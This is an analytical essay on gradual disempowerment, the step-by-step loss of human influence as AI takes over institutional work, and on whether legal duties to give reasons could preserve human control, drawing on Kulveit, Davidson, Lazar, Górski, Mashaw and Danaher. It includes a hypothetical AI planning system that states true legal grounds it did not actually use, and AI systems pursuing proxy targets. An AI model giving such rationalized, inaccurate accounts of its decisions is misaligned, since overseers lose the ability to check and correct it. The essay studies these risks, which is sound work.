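# Reason-giving duties as a safeguard against gradual human disempowerment

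## Gradual disempowerment and the proposal to require reasons

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human labour and judgment in them. People hand over one task after another, usually because a machine does it better, and eventually find that they can no longer take the tasks back or steer the institutions that depend on them. This differs from an older worry in AI safety, that a powerful system will seize control suddenly. One safeguard researchers have proposed is to insist that people remain able to understand what AI systems do inside institutions. The law already has a tool that could serve this purpose, the duty to give reasons, which requires a decision-maker to state the grounds of a decision to the people it affects, to a reviewing body or to the public.

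Suppose a city council has, over a decade, handed its budget, benefit claims and procurement to AI systems. The systems outperform the officials they replaced: they refuse fewer valid claims, pay suppliers less and forecast revenue more accurately. Local taxes have fallen, and residents still elect the council. Now suppose most residents want the city to run buses to its outer districts at a loss. A councillor can propose this, but the officials who understood the transport budget have retired without successors, and the budget system forecasts heavy costs that nobody on the council can check. The motion fails, as similar motions have before, even though every service works and no one has broken a rule. What would keep residents able to change what the city does?

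The city is imaginary, but some governments plan to move closer to it. The United Arab Emirates aims to move half of its government sectors and services within two years to agentic AI (software that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision) "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* reports that the country's first four government agents include one for procurement and one for tax auditing. Neither the target nor the launch of these agents shows how much judgment officials will give up. In Britain and the United States, reporters describe narrower delegation, mostly of screening applications and choosing which files a person should look at.

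### Why institutions serve people, and why they might stop

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out and named the thesis of gradual disempowerment in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They start by observing that large social systems have tended to work in people's favour. There are obvious exceptions, such as wars and pollution, but *Gradual disempowerment*, an introduction to the subject by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out in support of the thesis that populations have grown, incomes have risen and people live longer. Kulveit and his co-authors doubt that this is a permanent property of markets or states. They think it has lasted because these systems could not run without people.

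On this account, human influence works through two channels. One is explicit control, as when citizens vote and consumers choose what to buy. The other is dependence, which nobody designed. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and if it treats them badly enough, they stop paying, desert, or apply its rules less diligently. Even a government with no interest in its citizens' welfare has therefore had some reason to keep them healthy, educated and moderately content. Firms have needed people as both workers and customers. Culture has faced a similar limit, since a creed that made its followers unable to work or raise children tended to die out with them.

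AI weakens the second channel first. A state that can draw its revenue from automated companies and staff its offices with software loses little when citizens withhold their labour. The effect on explicit control is harder to see because people still vote and buy things. But politicians come to rely on AI systems to advise them on which laws to pass, to draft those laws, and even to tell them what the law currently is. Consumers account for a smaller share of total spending as wages shrink. People also form their preferences from films, news and conversation that AI increasingly produces, so AI systems may do much to shape the votes and purchases that were supposed to control them.

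Gradual disempowerment does not require an AI system to disobey anyone. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a financial firm whose AI trading systems beat human traders. The owners believe the firm has gained power, and its competitors adopt similar systems to keep up. Years later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI advisers, and the share price falls because the advisers had the better strategy. The systems did what their owners asked at each step, but the problem lies partly in what the owners asked for. Institutions guide their decisions by measures such as profit, error rates or viewing time, which match human welfare only roughly, and a more capable system pursues those measures harder. In the imaginary city, a benefits system told to cut mistaken payments might do so by demanding so much evidence that some eligible people give up applying. Human clerks with the same target might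 have made an exception for a neighbour.

Competition between firms is only one source of the pressure to delegate to AI. American states now face financial penalties if their food-stamp programmes make too many payment errors, and Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes them spending millions of dollars on untested AI to scan applications before benefits go out. Staff cuts can also create this pressure. Will's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (2026) reports that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called it "untenable" to keep a person supervising what the AI does. These cases fit the mechanism of gradual disempowerment, but any underfunded agency might respond the same way to any new labour-saving machine, so they are weak evidence about where delegation to AI eventually leads.

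Kulveit and colleagues argue that local losses of human influence become a general loss because the economy, the state and culture influence each other. Economic power shapes political decisions and the stories a society tells about itself, and changes in culture alter how people vote and spend. Ordinarily, this lets people use one institution to correct another, as when a government regulates an industry or the press exposes a government. If all of these institutions come to depend on AI for the same reasons, the one needed to correct a failure will have the same failure itself. The paper concludes that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible and amount to an existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent destruction of humanity's prospects.

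"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two degrees of the outcome. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and comforts, and may gain much more of both, while their share of influence over events shrinks. Economic growth may hide this shift. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs although the economy around them produces more than ever. The city with the good services and the failed bus motion is an example of relative disempowerment, and its residents would see little sign of it in their bank statements or hospital waiting times. It is uncertain whether relative disempowerment leads to absolute disempowerment, but people who have lost their influence cannot prevent it themselves.

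Gradual disempowerment may begin with people and machines working together. *Who's in Charge? (2026)*, a study of real conversations with chatbots, argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If the humans in those teams have stopped using their own judgment, and the teams still outcompete people who work unaided, then important work will drift away from human values even though humans still sign it.

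### Objections to the thesis

The most detailed criticism is Davidson's *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. Davidson, who also studies how small groups could seize power with AI, accepts the point about culture but finds the economic argument unconvincing. He argues that wages may disappear, but people will still own companies and other capital and receive the income from them. If AI systems earned wages, competition might push those wages down to subsistence, since anyone could copy the workers. If it didn't, a government could tax the wages at more than half. People with money would still decide which cultural products succeed.

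Ownership is very unequal, and Davidson expects the process to concentrate power among a few people. He thinks it would disempower everyone only if the AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued something other than what the people behind them intended. Otherwise the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming and agree to prevent it. He guesses that universal disempowerment with technical alignment solved is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

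Defenders of the thesis answer that someone can hold formal power without real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the name of the monarch, who once had a large say in how to spend it and now has almost none. In the same way, AI systems inside a ministry may serve the ministry as an organisation, with the minister reduced to approving what they produce. Owning capital is not a reliable protection either, since property rights last only as long as the state enforces them, and a person who can no longer earn a wage has nothing to fall back on if it stops. The royal example shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it lends little support to the claim that people lose power without noticing, because English kings lost theirs through civil war and revolution, which everybody noticed.

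The disagreement is largely about who counts as "humanity". Davidson finds the mechanisms much more convincing as an account of how most people lose influence while a small elite keeps it, without anyone in that elite plotting to take it. This concession covers most of what matters to the city's residents, because they cannot change the bus routes whether the real decision belongs to a machine or to the three people who own it.

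A different objection is that handing over control might be good. Davidson observes that human officials are often selfish, narrow-minded or incompetent, and that if AI systems were both more capable and better motivated, keeping decisions from them could be a grave mistake. Much of this is compatible with the thesis. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Permanent disempowerment also requires that people lose the realistic ways of taking back control. For example, a council that lets software run its procurement has only delegated the task if it could drop the software next spring. But if dropping the software would leave schools without food, the council has lost a realistic way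 to take back control, however good the procurement is.

Critics also argue that a gradual process, unlike a sudden takeover, gives people time to watch the problem develop, understand it better than they can today, and use capable AI to help solve it. Davidson concludes that work on the problem can largely wait. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a related doubt from sociology. He argues that scenarios of this type include only feedback that makes matters worse and omit feedback that would slow the process, so they describe a society that slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Historically, technologies have met with strikes, political movements and regulation, with wide differences between countries. He expects AI to provoke conflict well before it makes anyone obsolete, and he uses the term "social singularity" for the rupture that the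 mere expectation of advanced AI might cause.

Some of that friction is already visible. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports that officials of the US Department of Veterans Affairs have given assurances that AI will not replace claims processors, while Democrats in Congress worry about staffing levels. Jedlička's criticism weakens any forecast of a smooth, unopposed decline, but it does not show that the opposition would win. In the scenario, early adopters succeed, and those who hold back lose business or office to those who do not. People who want to resist need both a fair idea of what is happening and some means of influencing it. Jedlička also stresses that people respond to a technology as they interpret it, whatever its objective effects. If so, their response depends a great deal on what institutions let them see.

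The thesis is still a conjecture about systems more capable and more deeply embedded than those in use. 80,000 Hours considers the problem potentially very important but is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are, which seems about right. The case for examining safeguards does not depend on the extreme ending, because a city that people can no longer redirect is a bad enough outcome.

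### From understandable AI to a duty to give reasons

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several kinds of remedy: measuring how much influence humans still have, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening human control, and researching how to keep whole societies aligned with their members. One measure for strengthening control is to require that AI systems or their outputs be highly understandable to humans, so that people can still navigate the law, institutional processes and science on their own. Kulveit and colleagues do not work out who has to understand what, how well, or how understanding would turn into influence, but they do warn that institutions under competitive pressure will be tempted to circumvent measures of this kind.

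A duty to give reasons is one way to make the proposal concrete, with the advantage that courts and agencies have long experience with such duties. In the United States, for example, a lender that rejects a loan application must give the applicant the specific reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. She can then have the record corrected if the lender cites a missed payment that she actually made on time, or work on her credit history if it is too short. A regulator who collects many of these explanations may also notice that the lender treats one group of applicants worse than another.

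The second example is a policy decision. When a US federal agency issues a regulation, it must normally publish a statement of the rule's basis and purpose, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency's reasoning is arbitrary. This statement has a wider audience, since companies, campaigners, journalists and legislators can all read it and attack it. AI has started to enter this process, and Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports mounting concern that its use could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

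When only part of a decision is delegated to a machine, it is less obvious where a duty to give reasons should apply. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports the department's assurance that a member of staff will always decide each case. But the department wants to keep some of the model's criteria confidential to protect the benefit system, and researchers object that claimants learn too little about why they were selected. A claimant could receive a full explanation of the official's decision without learning why the model selected her claim. Being selected is itself a burden, and it falls mostly on people who had done nothing that needed correcting, since by the researchers' count only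 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error.

In the imaginary city, a duty to give reasons would require the council to publish why the budget system rejected the buses. Residents might discover that the forecast assumed almost no passengers after six in the evening, and dispute that assumption. Or they might accept the forecast and vote for the buses anyway, because they give the outer districts more weight than the system's targets do. Either way, they would take part in the decision again.

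For that to happen, several conditions must hold at once. The published reasons must be the ones that produced the decision, and people must be able to check them even when an AI system wrote them. Residents who understand one decision also need some way to see the combined effect of hundreds of others. Those who understand and object must have the practical power to reverse the decision or replace the system behind it. Finally, decisions that people can follow must not be much slower or much worse than those they can't. Otherwise, a neighbouring city that drops the requirement will offer lower taxes and better services, and the council will come under pressure to drop it too.

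## What counts as giving a reason

If the law required the city council to explain why it rejected the buses, the council could publish the budget system's source code, ask an official to write a persuasive memo after the vote, or tell residents that the route scored 41 when it needed 50. Each of these could pass for a reason, but none would help a resident much, so it matters exactly what the law requires the council to provide.

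The duty to give reasons covers consequential decisions, meaning those that materially affect people's lives or the course of an institution, whether they concern one person or a whole policy. It falls on the decision-maker, not the tool, so a council owes the explanation even if software made the forecast. In *Reasoned Administration*, which compares American and European administrative law, Mashaw (2007) notes that the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists this duty as part of a right to good administration. American lawyers find similar duties in the Constitution's guarantee of due process and in statutes.

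The duty to give reasons differs from transparency, though people often confuse the two. A council can publish all its records, data and software without telling residents why it cut a bus route. The duty also differs from a right to contest a decision. A defendant can appeal against a jury's verdict even though the jurors never state their reasons, and someone who loses in a country's highest court may receive detailed reasons but have no further appeal. Human oversight puts a person in a position to stop or alter what a system does, but that person can approve a thousand files without giving a reason for any of them. Lawyers have long distinguished between such safeguards. Mashaw recounts the American judge Henry Friendly's well-known list of eleven features of a fair hearing, which includes a statement of reasons, the right to know the evidence and judicial review as separate items.

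### Causes and justifications

The word "reason" can mean what caused a decision or what justifies it. Suppose a benefits office stops a man's housing payments and he asks why. One official tells him that a computer matched his name to a second address, a clerk accepted the match, and the payments stopped overnight. Another tells him that entitlement ends when a claimant moves out, and that he has moved out. The first official has given a cause, and the second has given a justification. Both may be telling the truth even if the clerk never thought about the rule and was trying to meet a quota of stopped claims.

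Lazar (2022) makes this difference precise in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*. Lazar defines explaining an act as giving an audience information from which it can reach a justified understanding of the act. A mere feeling of understanding does not count, and how much information is enough depends on what the audience wants to do with it. A causal explanation describes such things as the procedure officials followed and the options they had. A normative explanation gives the decision-maker's reasons for acting. Lazar also separates a "mere justification", which tells people why an act was permissible, from a "justifying explanation", which also tells them how and why it came about. The man with the housing payments would get a justifying explanation if the clerk had stopped them because he had moved out and the rule ends entitlement in that case.

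Lazar thinks a justification alone is not enough. Someone can use power for good ends without having any right to it, or by a procedure that nobody authorised, and people can only find this out if they learn how the decision was made and who made it. He thinks unjustified decisions need explaining too, since people may need an explanation most when a decision was wrong. His example is Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that sent debt notices to thousands of people it had classed as overpaid benefit claimants. A class action revealed that the system averaged people's incomes under a rule it should not have applied. Nobody could have learned this from a justification, because the decisions had none.

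### Four conditions

A stated reason must meet four conditions to achieve what supporters of the duty expect. It must be the actual basis for the decision, understandable to its audience, and specific to that decision, and a bad reason must have consequences.

An operative reason is one that actually produced the decision, so that the decision could have been different without it. Its opposite is a rationalization, which someone composes to fit a decision reached on other grounds. In a 1971 case about the route of an interstate highway, the US Secretary of Transportation had recorded no reasons for his choice and later explained it in sworn statements. The Supreme Court dismissed these as "post hoc" rationalizations and sent the case back for a fuller inquiry, in which officials might have to testify. But Mashaw points out that if an agency does state its reasons when it decides, an older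 precedent stops courts from questioning officials about their thinking unless there are signs of corruption or bad faith. Judges thus treat a statement's timing as rough evidence of its sincerity. Timing is much weaker evidence when software can compose a polished statement in the same second as it decides.

A sceptic might object that it is unfair to demand operative reasons of a machine when nobody knows why people really decide as they do. Lazar answers that an institution can explain a decision without analysing anyone's private motives, by showing which procedure its officials followed, what evidence they used, whether they treated similar cases alike and whether they had the authority to decide. I think this answers only part of the objection, because a file can show that an official looked at the bank statements but not that they influenced her decision.

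How understandable a reason has to be depends on who needs it. Lazar holds that a reasonably competent citizen should be able to understand the explanation, but he doesn't ask institutions to tailor it to each person's abilities. An auditor can use documents that would baffle a claimant, so one decision may need a separate explanation for each.

The specificity condition rules out boilerplate, which is standard wording that an office uses for many decisions and that explains little or nothing about any one of them. Under the EU's code of good administrative behaviour, officials should not base decisions on "brief or vague grounds" or leave out individual reasoning. To limit their workload, they may send a standard reply when a decision affects many people in a similar way, but anyone who asks must then get an individual one. For a general policy, being specific means responding to the main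 objections. An American appeals court held in 1968 that an agency's statement must let judges see which major policy issues came up and why the agency responded to them as it did.

Finally, a bad reason must have consequences. Mashaw's main example is a 1983 case in which a road-safety agency repealed one of its own rules without discussing whether to amend it instead. The Supreme Court found that this omission alone made the repeal arbitrary. An ombudsman or an audit office can also embarrass an agency into changing course. Better drafting can meet the other three conditions, but this one depends on the institutions around the decision-maker.

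### Five hard cases

Suppose a bank uses a model to reject a loan application and then sends the applicant a list of all the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it combines the facts about her. The list is true and may describe the mechanism as fully as anyone could, but she cannot use it. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that even if a company handed over its source code, weights and training data together, a consumer would learn nothing she could act on. The list also doesn't explain her particular rejection, because the same weights apply to every applicant. Górski notes that a model may in general give half its weight to income and yet turn down a particular person because of her credit history. A regulator with a team of engineers might learn a lot from the same list.

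Suppose the bank sends the applicant a clear letter saying that she earns too little, when the model rejected her because of her postcode. The letter is understandable and specific to her, but it is worse than no explanation, because she may spend two years trying to raise her income, and a regulator who reads a thousand such letters will see no sign that the bank avoids certain neighbourhoods. How often stated reasons are false is an empirical question, but this letter would satisfy a duty that required only clarity and detail.

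"Your score was too low" is a short, clear and true explanation of a rejection, but it doesn't tell the applicant why her score was low, because a score only summarises the grounds. Górski compares the bank to a Polish court that takes advice from an expert witness. The court cannot justify its judgment merely by recording that the expert reached a conclusion, and he thinks a bank that buys in a credit score should meet the same standard. He also recalls the Dutch childcare benefits cases, in which automated risk assessments contributed to discrimination against families while officials relied on results they could not explain.

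A bank does better if it tells the applicant that it would have approved her with 3,000 more in income. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation, because it identifies a change that would have reversed the outcome. If it is true, it is operative in the strict sense, and she can understand it and perhaps act on it. But the bank chooses which counterfactual to give. It may also be true that the model would have approved her if she had cancelled two credit cards, or if she lived across the river, and a bank that wants to hide those factors will mention the income. The explanation also gives a cause without justifying the decision, because it leaves out why 3,000 should make the difference.

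Counterfactuals are more powerful when the person asking can choose which fact to vary. Górski gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who learns that the lender would have approved someone aged 50 or younger, which could support a claim of age discrimination. Lazar recommends using counterfactuals to test whether a system treats like cases alike, by holding the relevant facts about two people constant, changing only their race, and seeing whether the decision changes. He adds that this test will not cure structural discrimination.

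The hardest case is an AI system that gives sound legal grounds it did not use. Suppose a planning system refuses a building because the application resembles others that the city refused in the past. The system then writes to the applicant that the building exceeds the height limit, which is true. This ground is clear, specific and legally sufficient, and the refusal would survive an appeal. In Lazar's terms, the stated ground is a mere justification. The applicant has little to complain about, since the city could lawfully refuse her anyway. The problem appears only when the system approves another building over the height limit because that application does not resemble past refusals.

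### What reasons are supposed to achieve

A reason is normally wider than the decision it supports. An official who refuses a building because it is over twelve metres tall has taken a position on every building over that height. This generality is the central idea of "Giving Reasons", an article by the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who later used the same title for a section of his textbook, *Thinking like a lawyer* (2009). Schauer argues that anyone who gives a reason appeals to a rule or principle broader than the case at hand. She therefore commits herself, at least provisionally, to deciding like cases in the same way, unless she can show that a later case is different. A parent who refuses a request because it is a school night has thus limited her later decisions more than one who answers "because I said so".

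Schauer's point explains the problem in the planning case. The letter appears to commit the city to enforcing its height limit, but the height limit does not govern what the system does next. A resident could never detect this from a single letter, but someone who collected several hundred could detect it by checking whether the stated grounds predict later decisions.

Lawyers credit reason-giving with other benefits too, which *Lost in Translation* (Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2023) sorts by who gains. The decision-maker makes better decisions, the person affected receives respect and a fair process, and the wider system gains authority because people can hold it to account, accept it as legitimate and learn from it how to behave.

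The first of these benefits depends on psychology. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, describe the expectation that judges who must write out their reasons will deliberate more and follow legal norms more strictly, although they also observe that many judicial decisions come with no detailed reasons. Wasserman Rozen and her co-authors object that this mechanism requires a human decision-maker, such as a judge who fears a scathing ruling on appeal, because a model does not consider how anyone will receive its output. They are right about the model, but people choose, configure and approve it, and those people can fear such a ruling if they must defend the model's grounds as their own.

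Reasons also make review possible. In a 1987 case about a football trainer who wanted to work in another member state, the European Court of Justice held that an authority refusing such a worker must tell him why, so that he can decide, knowing the relevant facts, whether there is any point in going to court. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article on how EU bodies use AI, likewise says the duty is meant to let individuals challenge decisions and let courts review them. In American rule-making, the duty also lets people who comment on a draft rule force the agency to consider problems it would rather ignore, because the agency must explain itself on the major issues.

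If these practical benefits were the only argument for requiring reasons, the argument would weaken as machines became more accurate. American courts decide how much procedure the Constitution requires by weighing the individual's interest, the risk of a mistaken decision and the likely value of an extra safeguard against the burden on the government. As a system's error rate falls, explanations prevent fewer mistakes, so requiring them becomes harder to justify under this test.

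Mashaw thinks that lawyers on both sides of the Atlantic have missed the deeper justification for requiring reasons. People can have reasons and judge them, so an authority that coerces someone without giving reasons treats her as an object of the law instead of a person subject to it. This argument does not weaken as decisions become more accurate. It seems to require that the stated reasons be the ones that actually led to the decision, because a letter giving false reasons manages the applicant without respecting her judgment. Wasserman Rozen and her colleagues go further and question whether a machine-generated explanation can acknowledge anyone's agency at all.

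Mashaw makes a parallel argument about democracy. Voters elect legislators, who delegate wide discretion to unelected officials, so the link between a vote and a particular decision is weak. Following the sociologist Max Weber, Mashaw holds that bureaucracies claim authority mainly on the basis of specialised knowledge, and that their explanations are the only evidence that they have used it. Citizens who disagree with a decision can still accept it as legitimate if they see it as a plausible attempt to serve a collective purpose. This argument fits the imaginary city fairly well. Its budget system may draw on more knowledge of transport than anyone on the council has, but until the council can explain how that knowledge applies to the buses, residents can judge the system only by its record.

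Some of these functions serve the person who receives the decision. Reasons help her correct a mistake, decide whether to appeal, and see that someone has treated her as capable of judging the answer. Other functions serve collective control. Giving reasons publicly commits officials to treating like cases alike, provides evidence that unelected officials are using their powers properly, and supplies material for legislators and journalists. The two groups overlap because individual complaints can alert legislators and courts to official misconduct. Mashaw suggests that legislators and courts may require officials to explain themselves to private citizens partly for this purpose.

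For collective control, however, Lazar argues that officials owe explanations primarily to the political community that authorises their power, and only secondarily to the people they decide about. They therefore need not explain every decision as they make it, as long as they can do so on demand, and explaining the system as a whole may be enough. Where publicity would defeat the system's purpose, as with military AI or a search engine that businesses would game, officials can explain the system to the public's representatives in private.

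A duty owed only to the recipients of decisions leaves a gap here. Mashaw notes that in American law, people who would benefit from a regulation, or who suffer indirectly from a decision about someone else, generally have no right to a hearing, judicial review or reasons. The residents of the outer districts are in a similar position, since nobody has refused them a benefit or sent them a letter. Under such a duty, the city could fully explain every parking fine and benefit decision without owing these residents any explanation about the buses.

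### Explaining the system or justifying its decisions

Much technical research on AI explanation has focused on causes. Górski describes the main kinds of tool. Some estimate how much each fact contributed to a result, for example that an applicant's age accounted for 40 per cent of the push towards rejection. Others build a simpler model that imitates the complicated one, or search for counterfactuals. He thinks these tools are mostly for engineers looking for faults, and that companies which pass their output on to consumers comply with the law in form only. When researchers showed lawyers passages in which the software had marked the words most relevant to its classification, the lawyers were unsure what to make of them.

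Górski's alternative is "justifiable AI". He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, or how someone arrived at an idea, and the context of justification, or the case for accepting it. People expect a judge to set out the facts and the relevant law and connect them by an argument, not to report what went on in her mind during the hearing. Górski wants a bank to justify rejecting a borrower in the same way, without describing the model's inner workings.

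Wasserman Rozen and her colleagues also criticize explanation tools, for a different reason. They conclude that the tools do little to help the person affected or improve decisions, but are very good at making people trust the system, whether or not it deserves that trust. They therefore urge regulators to reconsider whether to pursue explainability at all.

Lazar, who wants explanations, is closer to Górski than the labels suggest. He wants to know which rules a system applies, what data it learned from, whether a trivial change in the input would have reversed the result, and who is responsible for the system, but he does not ask for neuron-level detail. Górski cites with approval European guidance that asks organisations to disclose the categories of data they use and why these are relevant. Both would reject the list of weights and "your score was too low" as reasons. The remaining dispute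 is whether a justification must have some connection to what produced the output.

I think a justification must be operative in the decision to count as giving a reason, and Górski's comparison with judges helps to show why. A judge may begin with a hunch, but she is supposed to change her mind if she cannot write a lawful opinion to support it. The justification is operative in the sense that it could have stopped her, even though it did not give her the idea. A system that can write a respectable argument for either outcome lacks this constraint. A city could add it by having a separate check block any planning refusal without a valid legal ground.

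Even with that check, the system could enforce the height limit against some tall buildings but not others, and every letter it sent would still be correct. A causal explanation is of little use to an applicant whose building is too tall, because she would be refused anyway, but residents need one to find out why towers keep going up in one district and never in another.

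## From understanding an institution to being able to change it

If residents do find out why towers keep going up in one district and never in another, they still have to get the planning system changed. Supporters of a duty to give reasons assume that the knowledge will lead to the change, and their case rests on several other assumptions as well. Set out in full, the argument has seven premises:

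1. To redirect an institution, people must understand the grounds on which it decides.
2. The reasons for its separate decisions add up to that understanding.
3. The stated reasons are the operative ones, not rationalizations.
4. People can check the reasons as fast as the institution issues them.
5. People who find the reasons bad have the power to redirect the institution, by reversing a decision, changing a policy or replacing the decision-maker.
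6. The legibility cost is bearable. This is the speed, money or performance that an institution gives up so that people can follow and check its decisions.
7. The duty survives competition from institutions that do without it.

If all seven premises hold, a duty to give reasons keeps institutions under human direction. The argument needs all of them, so it is less certain than any one premise. Someone who gave each premise a 90 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, should give the whole argument slightly less than even odds (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). The premises are not independent, since slowing an institution down so that people can check its reasons makes premise 4 more likely and premise 6 less likely. Premises can also be partly true, and a duty that lets residents redirect some decisions is worth having even if it fails as a general safeguard.

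Premises 1 and 5 connect knowledge to power. If premise 1 is false, people can keep control without being given reasons, and if premise 5 is false, they can lose control even when they are given reasons.

### The threat of algocracy

One of the best-known arguments for something like premise 1 comes from a work of political philosophy, Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy*. Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so shape what people inside and outside the system can do. He intends the word to be neutral, and doesn't mean that machines seize power. An algocratic tax office may have human inspectors who approve every audit. He worries that nobody, including the inspectors, can follow why the software picks the people it does. He separates this from the more familiar worry about privacy, because a tax office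 could have everyone's consent to use their data and still be unable to explain how it uses the data.

Danaher models his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's four-step argument about epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. The first step is that public decisions have better and worse outcomes, and a procedure's legitimacy, meaning its right to make binding decisions, depends on how well it reaches the better ones. The second is that in any society, some people are better than others at identifying those outcomes. The third is that procedures are more likely to be legitimate if these people have sole or predominant authority. The conclusion is that a society should expect its decisions to become more legitimate if it hands them to a knowledgeable elite.

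Estlund presents this as a threat because anyone who judges governments only by their results seems forced to accept it. He rejects the conclusion because he thinks a government must be able to justify its procedures to people in terms they can understand. Experts may fail this test because they know more than they can put into words, or because their explanations make sense only to other experts.

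Danaher puts algorithms in the place of the experts. A society can defer to software for the same reason it might defer to a learned elite, because the software is more often right. He argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them. Since growing reliance on algocratic systems limits how far people can do either, he concludes that it threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

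The first step is his moral claim that results and procedure both matter, so good results have to be weighed against the loss of participation and understanding. He argues that if only results mattered, a court could treat witnesses cruelly whenever this made its verdicts more accurate, and that if only procedure mattered, nobody could object to a respectful hearing that predictably led to a terrible decision.

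The second step is factual, and Danaher illustrates it with an Amazon warehouse. Older warehouses stored similar products together. Amazon's software gives each incoming item a barcode and assigns it to whatever shelf has room, so very different products end up side by side. This wastes less and moves stock faster, but a worker can't find anything without a route from the software. The workers know what the system is for, but no one could follow how it works. He thinks public institutions could gradually reach the same condition, because officials adopt each system for good reasons and then build others on top of it.

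Danaher argues that a state which respects people as equals can't coerce them while telling them only what its software is for. On his view, even citizens who know that the tax software picks out the people most likely to evade tax must be able to scrutinise the factors that count against them. They don't need every detail of the code. He sees three obstacles to this kind of scrutiny. Companies and agencies keep their systems secret, machine learning produces rules that even programmers may be unable to interpret, and many results come from several programs interacting.

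Danaher is pessimistic about what to do. Citizens could dismantle algocratic systems, but the systems are everywhere, often unnoticed, and they do a lot of good. For example, software helps an understaffed tax office recover money for public services. It might also treat people more fairly. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has suggested that automated selection could protect minorities from officials' implicit bias. Danaher does not endorse this, because programmers can build the same bias into the software.

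The alternative is to accommodate the systems and help people keep up with them, and he finds fault with four ways of doing so:

- **Human review** fails when reviewers can't interpret the system. When experts can interpret it, everyone else has to trust the experts, and Estlund's problem returns.
- **Enhancing human thinking** with drugs or implants would at most bring more people up to the level of the cleverest humans, which is too low for systems that sort billions of data points.
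- **Recording officials** with phones and cameras gives citizens more data but no better understanding of it.
- **Personal AI assistants** could explain the other systems, but people would then depend on whoever built the assistant.

Danaher also draws a warning about assistants from chess. At the time, teams of humans and computers played the best chess, but top human players could be a handicap because they overruled the computer too often, and teams did better when the human deferred. He concludes that a legal ban on systems beyond expert understanding, combined with some enhancement of ordinary people's abilities, might work, but he doubts that the enhancement would arrive in time. Since he wrote in 2016, assistants have become by far the most realistic of his four options, which makes his worry about dependence on the assistants' makers more pressing.

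Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that this argument oversimplifies. Opacity makes a government illegitimate only because an opaque government goes on to violate its obligations to the public and the public's rights. For example, a minister who conceals the reasons for her decision may deprive someone of a fair chance to appeal. But algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, so the standards by which we condemn the minister apply less strongly to them. Volkov concludes that critics of rule by algorithm need a new argument, not that such rule is legitimate.

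This reply is weak against a duty that falls on the council rather than its software. It becomes stronger in the later stages of gradual disempowerment, when councillors approve whatever the software produces and no human decision-maker has duties that mean much.

Both philosophers are arguing about legitimacy, which is not quite the subject of premise 1. An occupying army may have no right to rule and still be easy to understand, but understanding it doesn't give people the power to remove it. The warehouse example is more useful here than the argument it illustrates. A manager who disliked the software couldn't simply switch it off, because nobody would know where to find the goods. In that case, people who stop understanding the system also lose the option of going back to working without it.

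### Judging institutions by their results

People redirect many things they don't understand. A patient whose treatment isn't working can find another doctor without learning pharmacology, and voters can vote out a government over prices and hospital queues without reading an impact assessment. If this kind of control is enough, premise 1 is false, and the imaginary city wouldn't need to give reasons as long as residents could measure its results and dismiss the council.

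Judging institutions by their results has advantages. Officials can disguise a bad reason in a well-written letter more easily than they can hide a late bus. Most people also have little motive to study how a ministry decides, since one vote rarely changes anything, but they notice when their rent goes up.

United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* argues that it is no longer enough to ask whether decisions were accurate and fair, and that oversight must also cover how systems make them. One reason it gives is that a biased algorithm may make millions of decisions a day, far too many for the ordinary appeals through which people can eventually overturn a flawed human judgment. This supports closer monitoring of results at least as much as it supports explanations, because statistics can reveal a bias that no single explanation would show. The article also argues that a statistically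 optimal decision can be unjust if nobody can explain it or answer for it. That may be right, but it is again a point about legitimacy, and it leaves open whether people could change the decision.

A better argument for premise 1 is that people can learn little from results when they can't see what would have happened otherwise. The city never ran the buses to its outer districts, so no one knows how many people would have used them. Residents see low taxes and good services, and by those measures the council is doing well. They would learn that the forecast assumed almost empty evening buses only if they saw the reasons for the decision.

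Dismissal is also imprecise, because it removes a decision-maker without making clear what the successor should do differently. If residents vote out the council, the new one inherits the same budget system. It could buy another, but that one might forecast from the same data. Voters who don't know why the old council refused the buses can't tell which candidate would do better.

Premise 1 therefore needs narrowing. People can stop a harmful system without knowing how it decides, as long as something else can do its work. They need to know the grounds for its decisions if they want to change one policy and keep the rest, as the residents do. How much they need to know depends on the change. To get the evening buses, the residents need to find one bad assumption in the forecast, and they can leave the rest of the model to specialists.

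### Perfect reasons without power

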